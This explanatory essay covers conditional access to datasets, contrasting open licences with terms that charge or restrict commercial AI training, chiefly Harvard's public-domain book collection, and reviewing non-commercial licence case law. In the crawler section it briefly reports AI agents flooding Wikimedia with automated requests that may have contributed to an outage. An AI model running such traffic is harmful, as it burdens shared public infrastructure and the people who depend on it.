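# Conditional access to datasets: free for non-commercial use, registered or paid for commercial use

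## What makes data open, and why some publishers now set conditions

In June 2025 the Institutional Data Initiative, a project of the Harvard Law School Library, released the text of 983,004 public-domain books from Harvard's shelves. Scholars and other non-commercial users can download the whole collection free. Under its *Terms of Use for Early-Access*, a company that wants to train a commercial AI model on the books has to contact the initiative first and negotiate.

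Under conditional access, the terms on which people can get data depend on who they are or what they want it for. A dataset's steward is the library, agency, company or community that holds it and decides how to publish it. The steward keeps the data free for most users and asks some, usually commercial users or only the largest firms, to register, state a purpose or pay. Open data, by contrast, is available to everyone on the same terms, an approach many governments and libraries adopted over the past two decades. Supporters of conditional access say it stops a few wealthy AI companies from taking most of the value of shared data. Critics reply that data with such conditions is not open, and that the conditions hurt small users most.

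### The Open Definition and the Creative Commons licences

"Open" has a fairly exact meaning in this field. *The Open Definition*, a standard that the non-profit network Open Knowledge maintains, states: "Open means anyone can freely access, use, modify, and share for any purpose". It allows only conditions that preserve provenance and openness, such as a requirement to credit the source.

The words that matter most for conditional access are "anyone" and "any purpose". Open Knowledge's *Open Definition Development*, a working version of the full text, turns them into separate clauses. An open licence must not discriminate against any person or group, exclude any field of endeavour, or impose a fee or royalty. It must also let people pass the work on, and even sell it. The publisher must provide the work as a whole, for no more than a reasonable one-time reproduction cost, and should let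 people download it without charge. A website that shows anyone the work, but only one page at a time, would fail the requirement to provide it as a whole.

Most publishers use a licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, rather than writing their own. Its standard licences use different combinations of four conditions: credit the author (BY), put adaptations under the same licence (SA, for share-alike), make no commercial use (NC), and share no altered versions (ND, for no derivatives). No licence contains both SA and ND, because SA sets terms for sharing adaptations and ND forbids sharing them. Creative Commons also offers CC0, a waiver for owners who want no conditions.

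| Licence | What it permits | Open under the Definition? |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Any use; the owner gives up all rights as far as the law allows | Yes |
| CC BY | Copying, changing and sharing for any purpose, with credit | Yes |
| CC BY-SA | The same, if adaptations carry the same licence | Yes |
| CC BY-ND | Copying and sharing for any purpose, with credit, unaltered | No |
| CC BY-NC | Copying, changing and sharing with credit, for non-commercial purposes | No |
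| CC BY-NC-SA | The same as BY-NC, if adaptations carry the same licence | No |
| CC BY-NC-ND | Copying and sharing with credit, unaltered, for non-commercial purposes | No |

Communia's *Open Definition 2.0 released* lists every version of CC BY and CC BY-SA up to 4.0 as conforming to the Open Definition. CC0 also conforms because the Definition accepts public-domain works. Every non-commercial (NC) licence fails the requirement to allow use for "any purpose", and every no-derivatives (ND) licence fails the requirement to allow modification.

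AI developers use the word "open" more loosely. In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) distinguish between datasets with an open licence, datasets that anyone can download but with no assurance about the rights, and datasets whose makers disclose enough for others to rebuild them. They also note that people often confuse the licence on a collection with the licences on its contents. Many people consider Dolma, a large training set from the research institute AI2, to be open data because the compilation has an open licence. But not all the texts in it have one, and a dataset's compiler cannot change the terms on other people's work.

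### How a steward can set terms

A steward can set terms in four ways. Copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it until the term of protection ends. The database right, which exists in EU law alongside copyright, lets whoever invested in assembling a collection stop others from extracting large parts of it. A contract binds the people who agree to it, which online usually means clicking to accept terms. Technical access, meaning control over the servers, lets the steward require a login, limit the number of requests or block unwanted programs.

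Copyright gives a library with old books little control over how they are used, because the term has expired on most of them and libraries seldom own the rights in the newer ones. Since 2019 an EU directive has allowed anyone to run automated analysis, including AI training, on lawfully accessible works unless the rightholder has opted out in a machine-readable form. Open Future's *Publishing cultural heritage in the age of AI* (2025) notes that a library generally cannot opt out on its own initiative, because the choice belongs to the rightholder.

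The database right does cover collections of public-domain works, but Paul Keller, who wrote that paper for the European think tank Open Future, advises museums and libraries against relying on it. He worries that they would be restricting access to material that copyright law has already released. The remaining options are contracts and technical controls on access. The Harvard collection uses both by allowing downloads only to people who have shared their contact details and accepted the terms. A contract does not bind someone who gets the files from somebody else, which helps to explain why the same terms forbid users to pass the data on.

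### What it costs to make, copy and serve data

The marginal cost of a digital file, meaning the cost of supplying one more copy, is close to zero, and one person's copy takes nothing away from anyone else's. Much of the economic case for open data follows from this. Once a dataset exists, any price above the cost of copying turns away some people whom the steward could have served for almost nothing. The Open Data Handbook accordingly includes price in its definition of open data, which must cost no more than its reproduction and must come in bulk and in machine-readable form.

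None of this pays for making the first copy. Somebody has to scan the books, turn the images into text, work out which titles are out of copyright and clean up the result. Checking the rights can be enough to stop a project. Baack and colleagues cite a New York Public Library estimate that about 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the public domain because their copyright was never renewed, but nobody has yet identified which books they are.

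Computing is a smaller part of the cost than one might expect. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding and removing duplicate page scans for a new edition of the Harvard collection took 164 hours of single-core processing time. The team designed nearly the whole process to run within a month on one small machine. The exception was using a small language model to score how predictable each of 1.39 billion paragraphs is, which needs months of dedicated graphics-processor time. Unrestricted gifts from Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the trading firm Jane Street funded the work, so some large AI developers already contribute to this collection through donations.

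Serving data costs money, and the cost rises with use. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, serves about 25 billion page views a month, according to its *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. It uses two primary data centres and five smaller ones that keep copies of popular pages close to readers. Keller quotes Wikimedia's slogan for the problem, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". Readers' donations have long covered much of the cost of serving these pages.

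### How training differs from reading

A person using a digital library opens one or a few books, while a company training a language model wants all of them, because the model learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. The company copies the collection once, cleans and filters it internally, and can reuse it for every later model.

Lowry-Duda and colleagues name three models that had used the Harvard books by August 2026. TypewriterLM was trained only on English written before 1913, and 97.7% of its 54 billion tokens (the word fragments used to measure text) came from the collection. Another "vintage" model, talkie-1930, was trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 text that included the books. The developers of K2-V2, a general reasoning model, used the books as a source of long documents in a middle stage of training. A developer who holds the files has no technical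 need to come back for the next model, so the best time for the steward to ask for anything in return is before the download.

Stewards deliver data in three ways, and the difference matters for any conditions they set. With item access, users view or download pages, images or books one at a time. With interface access, a program queries the steward's server through an interface called an API and gets back the matching records. With bulk access, users receive the whole collection at once. Training requires data in bulk, but a developer can also assemble a bulk copy from individual items by sending a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) through every page of a site.

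Finished AI products create a separate demand for web pages. Some chatbots fetch pages in real time to answer a question, and may fetch the same page again for the next user. Keller observes that a site's logs show both this traffic and the collection of training data as "bots". A library that blocks bots to keep its books out of training sets therefore also blocks an AI assistant that a student has asked to find and summarise one of them.

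### From public-sector information to the scraping disputes

The European rules on open data began in 2003, when the EU adopted a directive on the re-use of public-sector information, such as maps, weather records and company registers. Governments could decide whether to allow re-use, but if they did, they had to offer the same terms for comparable uses and charge no more than their costs plus a reasonable return. A 2013 revision normally limited charges to marginal cost. It also extended the rules to libraries, museums and archives, but let them charge more. The Open Data Directive of 2019 made re-use free of charge as a general rule, but still allowed these institutions to charge.

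Meanwhile, activists were working out what "open" should mean. According to Open Knowledge's *History* of the Open Definition, drafts circulated in 2005, followed by version 1.0 in July 2006 and version 2.1 in November 2015. Most of the text came from the Open Source Definition, which sets the equivalent rules for software. Governments began to build on the idea, and the United States opened its Data.gov portal in 2009.

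Conditions on bulk access to public-domain books existed before chatbots made them controversial. Google started scanning Harvard's books in 2006, and its agreements with partner libraries limited what others could do with the scans. HathiTrust, a large shared library of digitised books, still tells researchers in its guide, *Requesting and Using Research Datasets*, that they may use Google's scans only for scholarly research and never commercially. An official of their institution must sign an agreement with Google before they receive any scans.

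The disputes over AI training became public in 2023, when journalists reported on Books3, a dataset containing the text of more than 170,000 books. Many were in copyright, and the texts apparently came from a website that had no right to distribute them all. Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024) notes that lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Bloomberg cited Books3. Many developers responded by disclosing less about their training data, as Baack and colleagues describe. Some bought access. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) accuse powerful technology firms of locking up data through exclusive agreements and sometimes ignoring site owners' access signals. Creators and publishers have responded with licences, lawsuits and blocking. Macpherson and Tumadóttir see an "already-measurable decrease"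 in what is openly available online.

Researchers had few sources of legally safe text before June 2025, when two large collections appeared within a week of each other. The research group EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, as fully open data. Harvard released the other, Institutional Books, on less open terms. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) attributes the difference to the publishers' roles. EleutherAI gathers material that others have already put online, while Harvard looks after its own collection and has to sustain it.

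### What crawlers cost public sites

Bandwidth for downloading images, video and other media from Wikimedia's sites grew by 50% between January 2024 and the spring of 2025. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* attributed the growth to AI crawlers rather than human readers. The figure covers only media files, though people often repeat it as growth in all of Wikimedia's traffic. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, point to demand for the 144 million files on Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's media library.

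Bots also cost more per page than people do. Human readers mostly want the same popular pages, which nearby caching centres can supply cheaply. Crawlers request everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, which have to come from a primary data centre. According to the foundation, bots make up 35% of page views and 65% of the most expensive traffic. *Mining the commons*, an essay in a policy journal, concludes that Wikipedia's donors are unwittingly subsidising proprietary AI training.

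Reports from 2026 suggest that the load has kept growing. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports that visits by AI harvesting bots rose by more than 60% in twelve months, according to 51Degrees, a company that sells device-detection software. In October, Wikimedia said that OpenAI's agents had sent millions of automated requests to its servers and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a public interface to its database of facts. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers gave answers more than 20 hours old.

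Libraries describe similar trouble, but with fewer figures. *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) reports that scrapers are slowing or crashing academic library sites. *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* (Stroshane, 2026) says the American Library Association is receiving reports of automated searches flooding library catalogues.

The most exact measurement comes from kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux operating system. Ryabitsev (2026), in *Creepy crawlies*, found that generating web pages for scrapers kept 14 processor cores busy at any one time, more than all legitimate uses of the site combined. Almost none of that work was necessary, because anyone can download the project's entire history for free with one command. The crawlers instead request a separate web page for each of about 1.48 million recorded changes, and can do so again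 in each of 922 near-identical copies of the code, for a total of well over a billion pages.

These figures count bandwidth, processors and failed queries, not the monetary cost of crawling. They also concern page-by-page crawling and interface queries, whereas the conditions on collections like Harvard's apply to bulk downloads. Kernel.org's experience shows that offering free bulk access does not by itself stop crawlers from loading web pages. Server load is therefore a good reason to limit heavy traffic from anyone, but a weaker reason to charge a company for a file that a university gets free, because both downloads cost the same to serve.

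Creative Commons says that some institutions, including the National Library of the Netherlands and Trove, the Australian national library's online service, have restricted access in response to AI. It warns that the public loses access to its heritage as a side effect. Keller proposes leaving single items open to everybody, managing the interfaces with keys and rate limits, and putting conditions only on bulk access. Besides server load, Keller gives two reasons for treating commercial users differently. Their payments would help cover digitisation and preparation, and without conditions a few well-funded firms would capture most of the value of collections that the public paid for.

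## What conditional access is, and what it is not

Under conditional access, a student and a technology company get different terms. A library that makes every visitor accept the same terms is restricting access, but that is not conditional access. Keller's plan to leave single items open and put conditions on bulk downloads depends on telling conditional access apart from similar arrangements.

### The definition

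Four variables describe any arrangement for accessing data: who the user is, what they want the data for, which channel delivers it, and what the steward asks in return. The user might be a student, a start-up or one of the world's largest companies. The purpose might be a history thesis or a commercial language model. The channel is item, interface or bulk access. The steward may ask for nothing in return, or for a name, a stated purpose, a credit line, a promise not to pass the data on, a report on the results, or money.

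Access to a dataset through a given channel is conditional if the steward's terms depend on who the user is or what the data will be used for. It is open if the terms are the same for everyone and require nothing beyond what the Open Definition allows. Plenty of data falls into neither group. For example, if a steward charges every user a flat €500, the data is not open, but access is not conditional either, because everyone gets the same terms.

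This test must be applied to one channel at a time because a collection's status can differ between channels. For example, a museum may let anyone view each painting for free but charge companies for the whole image archive. Access to individual paintings is then open, but bulk access is conditional.

Rules based on the user and rules based on the purpose can also lead to opposite results. Suppose a historian employed by a drug company wants old medical books for a scholarly article. The historian would qualify for free access under a rule based on purpose, but not under a rule that companies must pay. A university laboratory building a model for sale would qualify under a rule that favours universities, but not under one that favours non-commercial purposes.

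### Which channel should carry the conditions

The Europeana Foundation, which runs Europe's shared platform for digitised heritage, commissioned Keller's December 2025 paper from Open Future. In it Keller distinguishes four access conditions:

- **Open:** the steward adds no restrictions to those in the law, and users can stay anonymous. Basic protection against abuse, such as a limit on requests, is acceptable.
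- **Controlled:** anyone can have access on the same published terms. The steward may issue keys, cap volumes, keep logs or ask users to click through a licence.
- **Conditional:** users or purposes that meet published criteria, such as accredited research, get access. For others the steward can decide case by case and ask for fees or reports.
- **Closed:** nothing is available online, though people may still be able to consult the material in a reading room.

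Keller crosses these conditions with the three channels and scores each of the twelve combinations against three principles: open access to knowledge, equitable access without discrimination, and the economic sustainability of the institution. The scores for bulk access are:

| Principle | Open | Controlled | Conditional | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access to knowledge | Supports | Mixed | Mixed | Conflicts |
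| Equitable access | Supports | Supports | Mixed | Conflicts |
| Economic sustainability | Conflicts | Mixed | Supports | Supports |

Open access gets full marks on all three principles for single items, and controlled access does so for interfaces. No type of access does so for bulk data. Controlled and conditional access tie there, with one full mark and two mixed marks each. Controlled access gets its full mark on equity, and conditional access gets its full mark on sustainability.

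Keller prefers conditional access for two further reasons. First, uniform terms and rate limits do little to manage large commercial users, so controlled bulk access becomes "quasi-open" in practice. Second, conditional access causes only a limited loss of equity, because few people need a whole collection and everyone can still use individual items and the interface on equal terms.

All 36 scores in the full matrix are Keller's judgements, made without measuring what bulk downloads cost or how many users each arrangement would turn away. The most consequential score is the "conflicts" that open bulk access receives for sustainability. Keller defends it by saying that bulk reuse has the highest operating costs, provided that rate limits protect the other channels. Kernel.org's experience with server load suggests otherwise, since its costs came from page-by-page crawling. The score is easier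 to defend if sustainability includes the cost of scanning and preparing the books, which free downloads don't recover. An institution could check this against its accounts, and could check the equity score by recording which applicants it refuses.

Keller also names two principles that the matrix leaves out, the trustworthiness of collections and support for research, education and innovation. Open bulk access might have scored better if the matrix had included research and innovation, since researchers and small developers need whole collections too.

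Keeping single items open is easier to justify. Open item access already gets full marks for sustainability, so conditions would not improve that score, and they would shut out the general public the institution exists to serve. Keller adds that open viewing is established practice and that AI alone does not justify new restrictions on it. If crawlers overload the pages, the institution can slow them down, block bots that do not identify themselves, and direct heavy users to the interface or the bulk file.

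A company can try to avoid the conditions by crawling the open items instead of asking for the bulk file. Keller accepts that the model works only if institutions can steer such users away from crawling, either through technical limits or by making the official dataset attractive enough that they accept its terms. Keller also expects that institutions will have to pool their collections before the model is financially viable.

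### Copyleft, dual licensing, privacy and refusal

Copyleft, the share-alike rule in licences such as CC BY-SA, is a condition on access, but it is not conditional access because it applies equally to every user and every purpose. It may be a heavy burden for a company that wants to keep its improvements to itself, while a volunteer may hardly notice it. The company is still free to sell its adaptation as long as it shares it on share-alike terms.

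Dual licensing means offering the same material under two licences. Some software companies publish a program under a copyleft licence and sell a second licence to customers who would rather not share their changes. Anyone can use the free licence for any purpose, so this is not conditional access. Dual licensing is conditional access when the licence available to a user depends on their purpose. According to its *Data Licensing Information*, the Indonesian disaster-mapping service PetaBencana.id offers its data free under CC BY-NC for non-commercial use and under CC BY, together with a commercial agreement, for everything else.

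The pairing looks fragile because CC BY lets a recipient share the data with anyone for any purpose. Unless the commercial agreement prevents it, the first paying customer could supply all the others. Dual licensing also requires rights to license, and a library usually has none in books whose copyright has expired.

Health data is a harder comparison because hospitals and disease registries often admit only approved researchers with an approved project. T therefore varies with user and purpose, and the formal definition covers these arrangements. But their restrictions exist to protect patients. A leaked record harms the patient whether a university or a company leaked it, and payment does not reduce that harm. In the dispute over conditional access, stewards would be content for anyone to read the data, and their conditions concern who bears the cost of a collection and who gains from it.

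Archives also impose protective restrictions. In Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101*, published in March 2026, Dave Hansen describes advising on collections so sensitive that access could put living people in physical danger. Hansen, whose organisation represents authors who want their work to reach a wide public, supports limits on such material after a review of its particular risks, but objects to restricting whole collections based on the technology a user brings.

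Hansen's main target is the University of Virginia's Archival AI Protocol, a standard for archives whose core rule is "No access without control". Under the Protocol, a developer may not train a model on archival material unless the archive can trace the material's influence through the finished model. The archive also claims a "Right to Stop", which would let it demand that the developer destroy a model. Hansen argues that nobody can meet the tracing requirement, which makes it "in practice, a blanket prohibition". Researchers can only estimate statistically how much a training document contributed to an answer, and no chain of custody connects the two.

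Access is conditional only if excluded users could provide what the steward asks for. Otherwise it is closed, even if the steward calls it conditional. A price that no company could pay, for example, would close the dataset to commercial users.

The Protocol permits some uses of AI. It prefers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents when someone asks a question and cites them in the answer. Hansen considers its citation rules for such systems achievable and largely sensible. Archives following the Protocol would therefore offer conditional access to retrieval systems while closing their collections to training. The Protocol exempts public-domain material, though Hansen sees no clear reason why its principles should stop at the public domain.

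### The Harvard books

The Institutional Data Initiative's Harvard collection is the most developed example of conditional access to a library collection. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes different terms for different parts of it. Anyone could use the catalogue data from the start. The text became a gated dataset, which people can download only after identifying themselves and accepting terms. The Initiative held back the page scans but offered to share them with researchers and libraries who wanted to review them. Cargnelutti and colleagues call this "minor friction" that can help a community form.

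#### What users and companies agree to

To get the text, a user must log in to Hugging Face, where it is hosted, share contact details and accept the Institutional Data Initiative's terms. The user promises to use the text only for non-commercial purposes, to credit the Initiative and Harvard Library in public work, and not to pass on any of the data. The user also agrees to cover Harvard's losses and legal fees if a breach leads to a claim, and to bring any dispute in Massachusetts courts. Harvard can change the terms at any time and expects users to keep checking them.

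Users can make derivative works but can share only results that are significantly transformed and cannot substitute for the books. The examples given are evaluations, summary statistics and visualisations. They do not include trained models, although these are an obvious product of such a dataset. In practice the Initiative seems to accept the sharing of trained models, since Lowry-Duda and colleagues, most of whom work there, present the published model TypewriterLM as an example of how developers have used the collection.

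The requirement to contact the Initiative first applies to anyone who plans a commercial use or is affiliated with a commercial organisation, so the drug company's historian would have to contact it too. Open-source projects are welcome even if their work indirectly helps companies, provided they have no commercial affiliation or intent, but that distinction is difficult to draw. The terms contain no price, approval criteria or deadline for a reply. According to Keller, the Initiative has encouraged commercial users to negotiate individual agreements that include a financial contribution.

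These conditions are not meant to keep AI developers away. *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* (Leppert, Cargnelutti and Brobston) lists the development of foundation models first among its uses. AI companies also help fund the Initiative's work, and a radio report carried by Connecticut Public (2025) described the chance to train on such collections as what they get in return. Greg Leppert, the Initiative's executive director, said in the same report, "The goal is not to give advantaged access to the AI companies." The terms include no rule on whether a donor's request gets the same treatment as any other company's, so outsiders have to trust that it does.

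#### Why users may not pass the books on

Without the no-resharing condition, the other terms would achieve little, because any company could avoid agreeing to them by downloading a copy that a researcher had reposted. Keller defends the condition for this reason and notes that Mozilla's Data Collective, another data-sharing project, also uses it. Alek Tarkowski of Open Future wrote, in an earlier comparison of Harvard's dataset with the fully open Common Pile, that control over copies also lets the Initiative find out who its users are and negotiate with the largest AI companies.

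Under this control, a researcher who trains a model on a cleaned-up selection of the books cannot publish that selection for others to check, although doing so is normal practice in open science. The Corpus of Open Greek shows how awkward the rule can become. It contains about 594 million words of Greek, about 89% of them from the Harvard books, and includes the full text of each work. Its compilers put it on Hugging Face behind a copy of the Institutional Data Initiative's terms, which forbid redistributing even parts of the collection. They do not say whether they had permission. Either the ban has exceptions that other users cannot see, or a university project has publicly broken it.

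#### What users objected to

Complaints about the terms soon appeared on the dataset's own page. In *License discussion*, PatentPilotAI (2025) congratulated the team but predicted that big AI companies would find a way to take the data while everyone else avoided it, and recommended a permissive licence like those common in open-source software. Another user questioned restricting text extracted from public-domain books, and expected the terms to mainly hurt researchers who wanted to publish their results openly. A third asked for evidence on whether the terms affected commercial companies or small open-source users more. These are a few people's predictions, but the request for evidence was a good one.

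Some contributors suspected that Google, which scanned the books, was responsible for the restrictions. A librarian cited Google's contract with the British Library, which requires the library to try to prevent commercial downloading and redistribution of the scans. Others thought Harvard Library had set the limits itself. One pointed out that Google's commercial restrictions typically last 15 years and that the Harvard scans date from 2010 or earlier. Nobody produced Harvard's contract, so the discussion did not settle who set the limits.

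#### Whether the terms have changed

The Initiative replied within days that the final version would come out under a permissive licence. Greg Leppert also told a mailing list for Wikimedia researchers that the terms were "time-bounded" and that the eventual goal was a more traditional open model. By this account, the conditions are a temporary experiment, meant to favour open and non-commercial users while the Initiative seeks support from commercial ones.

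Fifteen months after the release, the promised licence did not seem to be in place. The discussion page showed no change by March 2026, and the Corpus of Open Greek still had the early-access terms in September. This evidence is indirect, since a copy of the terms can remain after the original has been replaced.

The Initiative has meanwhile released 22.6 million illustrations and other images extracted from the page scans, described in *Institutional Books — Visual Elements* (Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026). It has also published a separate collection, made with the Boston Public Library, of text from 1.47 million newspaper pages. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) calls this collection an "open dataset", and the library describes it as openly available. Developers use "open" loosely, so this does not establish which licence applies,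 but neither account mentions a separate route for companies.

### Harder cases

A login page is poor evidence of conditional access. The AI company empathyai asks for contact details before anyone can download its *books-ner-dataset*, which it built from Project Gutenberg's free e-books. But the data is under CC0, so users may do anything with it, including repost it without the login. Until someone does, access is controlled in Keller's sense. Another dataset on Hugging Face, a test for language models, sits behind a similar page to keep it out of their training data. A model that has already seen the questions can score well from memory, which makes the test worthless. The publisher is not concerned with who profits from the dataset.

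Conditional access can depend on the purpose of the use rather than on whether the user is commercial. Source Library's *AI & Data Licensing* covers a website of historical texts with new translations. Search engines may index the pages, and AI assistants may read one when a person asks them to, even though large companies run most of these services. Training a model requires a separate licence, so a company that may index the pages for its search engine still needs permission to train a model on them.

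Sometimes the steward did not choose the condition. HathiTrust's agreement with Google limits the use of Google's scans to scholarly research, and HathiTrust offers companies no paid alternative, so access is conditional for scholars and closed for companies. Hansen at first criticised the National Library of the Netherlands for refusing commercial AI developers material that it supplied for a government-backed Dutch language model. Authors Alliance later published a correction saying that the library supplies only public-domain works for the Dutch model, and restricts copyrighted ones because of agreements with publishers and the bodies that collect royalties for authors. In both cases the terms vary with the user, but the steward cannot waive the condition, and any payment may go to somebody else.

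In the last case, a steward publishes the complete data for any purpose and also sells a faster feed, with technical support, at one price for everybody. Neither the free file nor the feed is conditional, because each has the same terms for all users. The data remains open because nobody needs the feed to get it. This no longer holds if the steward charges companies for a feed that universities get free, or cuts back the free file until large users have no real choice but to pay.

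Keller cites Wikimedia Enterprise, the best-known service of this kind, as a precedent for conditional access, while Hansen cites it as a better alternative because Wikimedia gave heavy users a paid channel without taking free access away from anyone else. Hansen's description fits the definition better as long as a company that doesn't pay can still download a complete and usable copy of the data.

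## Where non-commercial use ends

A historian who works for a drug company has to contact the Institutional Data Initiative before using the Harvard books, even for a scholarly article. If the books carried a Creative Commons non-commercial licence, the historian could probably use them without asking. Those licences define a non-commercial use as one "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation", regardless of who employs the user.

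Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation* confirms that whether a use is non-commercial depends on its primary purpose, and that no class of user automatically qualifies or is excluded. The definition includes the word "primarily" because hardly any activity is completely unconnected to commerce.

Creative Commons deliberately kept its definition of non-commercial use vague because it thought no list of permitted uses could be complete. The definition lists only one use, swapping files without payment, which counts as non-commercial. A steward cannot make the definition more precise by posting a stricter explanation beside the licence, because the explanation does not become part of the licence. Creative Commons says conflicts over the meaning seem to be few, but it cites a survey from 2009, long before companies wanted whole collections for training.

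### What people think it means

The market research firm Netpop Research surveyed American internet users for Creative Commons' *Defining "Noncommercial"* (2009), first people who create online content and then people who use content made by others. Respondents rated particular uses from 1 (definitely non-commercial) to 100 (definitely commercial). In a separate, informal poll, people around the world who already knew Creative Commons well answered similar questions.

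Creators and users generally thought a use was commercial if it earned the user money or involved advertising. The survey found "more uncertainty than clarity" about most other uses. Use by a non-profit organisation, for instance, seemed less commercial than use by a company, but not clearly non-commercial. Creators were usually more lenient than users, except about private use, so some people may be avoiding uses that the owner would have accepted.

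Creative Commons reported that when Netpop showed people the licence's own definition, 87% of creators and 85% of users found it essentially the same as their own or compatible with it. That agreement does little to settle disputes, because the same people were unsure how to classify particular uses. Creative Commons suspected that they were reading a simpler rule into the text, namely that nobody makes any money. The better-informed group in the informal poll was more accepting of advertising and of charges that only recover costs.

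### The Cologne photograph

A German case shows how hard the definition is to apply, even to a single picture. A photographer posted a photo of a demonstration on Flickr under a BY-NC licence. Deutschlandradio, a public broadcaster funded by a compulsory levy, used part of the photo to illustrate an article on its website, and the photographer sued.

The Cologne District Court ruled in March 2014 that "non-commercial" in a licence meant purely private use, so a broadcaster had broken the licence. Raab (2014), in *Cologne District Court equates non-commercial use with private use*, objected that the court's reading does not match the licence's own definition.

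The appeal court, OLG Köln (2014), rejected the district court's reading in October. It held that the specific use matters, not the user's general role, so a public body does not qualify just because it makes no profit. The judges also distinguished "non-commercial" from "non-profit", drawing on a Creative Commons brochure to reason that a charge can be "monetary compensation" even if it only covers costs.

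The court still had to decide whether a website funded by a levy was commercial. The judges considered the wording, the brochure, photographers' possible motives and the 2009 survey. They read the survey as showing that users had placed the activities of government bodies at 65 to 75 on the 100-point scale. They found no clear answer. Under German law, doubts about standard terms count against whoever imposed them, in this case the photographer. Deutschlandradio could therefore use the picture, at least as long as it gained no direct financial advantage.

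Raab (2015), in *OLG Köln rules that publication of photo on Deutschlandradio website*, presents the court as finding that illustrating an article is not commercial. The judgment is narrower, since the broadcaster won the point only because the term "non-commercial" was unclear. A steward who publishes data in Germany under a non-commercial licence that doesn't clarify the term could lose the same point for the same reason.

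Deutschlandradio lost the case anyway. It had cropped out the photographer's name and had not stated in the credit line that the photo was cropped. Under that version of the licence, any breach ends the permission automatically. The court banned further use and ordered the broadcaster to pay €482.13 towards the photographer's legal costs, but awarded no damages. Someone who republishes a BY-NC dataset for pure research could lose permission in the same way by getting the credits wrong.

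### Copy shops and contractors

Great Minds, an American non-profit, publishes a mathematics curriculum free under BY-NC-SA and also sells printed copies. Some school districts paid FedEx shops to print the free version. Great Minds argued that the shops were making commercial use of its work and owed it royalties.

In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc.* (2018), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled that FedEx had not broken a non-commercial licence when schools paid its shops to copy licensed material. Nobody disputed that the schools' own use was non-commercial, and the court treated the shops as the schools' agents. It saw no reason to distinguish a school whose staff make the copies from one that pays a shop to make them. FedEx conceded that its copying would have broken the licence if it had been acting for itself.

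The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Great Minds v. Office Depot, Inc* (2019). Great Minds argued that this second case differed because Office Depot actively solicited the printing work, according to Creative Commons' case summary, *Great Minds v Office Depot*. The court rejected the argument and refused a rehearing in February 2020, Creative Commons noted.

By analogy, a university should be able to rent a cloud company's processors, or pay a contractor, to train a research model on data licensed for non-commercial use, even though the company or contractor profits from the job. The analogy does not hold if the contractor keeps the data or the model for its own products, because it is then no longer acting only for the university. The Second Circuit added that a licensor can rule out contractors in the licence, which Great Minds had not done.

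### Does the condition reach the model?

Whether AI training has a non-commercial purpose matters only if the developer needs the licence. Creative Commons states explicitly that the non-commercial condition does not restrict uses that a copyright exception already allows, even commercial ones. In the EU, the exception for automated analysis may cover training if the rightholder has not opted out. In the United States, developers rely on fair use.

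*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2026) summarises the best-known American ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A company that had lawfully obtained a non-commercial dataset could make the same fair-use argument. If a court accepted it, the non-commercial condition would not restrict the training. But one trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the argument concerns copyright licences. Harvard's terms are a contract over books that are mostly out of copyright, so their enforceability depends on contract law.

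The other question is whether a model inherits the conditions of its data. CC BY-NC covers both the original work and "Adapted Material", which Creative Commons defines as material that derives from the original and is itself subject to copyright or similar rights. A translation of a novel is one example. Creative Commons also gives the example of a music video whose song is under a non-commercial licence. Nobody may use the finished video commercially, even if the images have no such restriction.

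A trained model is harder to classify, because it is a long list of numbers calculated from many works. If it can reproduce long passages of a protected book, the owner has a good argument that the book is in some sense inside the model, and that whoever copies the model copies the book. If the model has kept only general patterns of language, it contains nothing that belongs to the owner, and the non-commercial condition does not apply to it. The answer could therefore differ between two models trained on the same dataset, or between two books used to train the same model.

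Research by the Open Data Institute and Duke University found that commonly used licences do not clearly allocate rights in the models and outputs that developers make from data. MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, funded the research.

### Four examples

**A university model that a spin-off later sells.** A university trains a language model on a non-commercial collection for a research project, and two years later a spin-off company starts selling access to the model. Working at a university does not make the researchers' use non-commercial, but their purpose might. If they trained the model to study it, the training was non-commercial at the time. However, the definition does not specify when to judge the purpose or how firm a commercial plan has to be before it counts. A grant application that promised a spin-off would weaken the researchers' case.

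The spin-off's position depends on whether the model contains protected parts of the collection. The position is mostly clear if the company goes back to the texts to train an improved version, because that is new copying for a commercial purpose and needs permission unless an exception applies.

Suppose a company laboratory compares two training methods on the data, publishes the results and puts nothing into a product. Since companies are not excluded, it can reasonably claim that its use is non-commercial. But a company gains reputation, recruits and know-how from publishing, and nobody has set out how to weigh those gains under the word "primarily". The brochure that the Cologne judges consulted called a picture on a private company's website "quite clearly" commercial, even if visitors pay nothing. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that only the use matters. Harvard requires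 anyone affiliated with a company to get in touch first. This rule is cruder, but the laboratory can at least tell that it applies.

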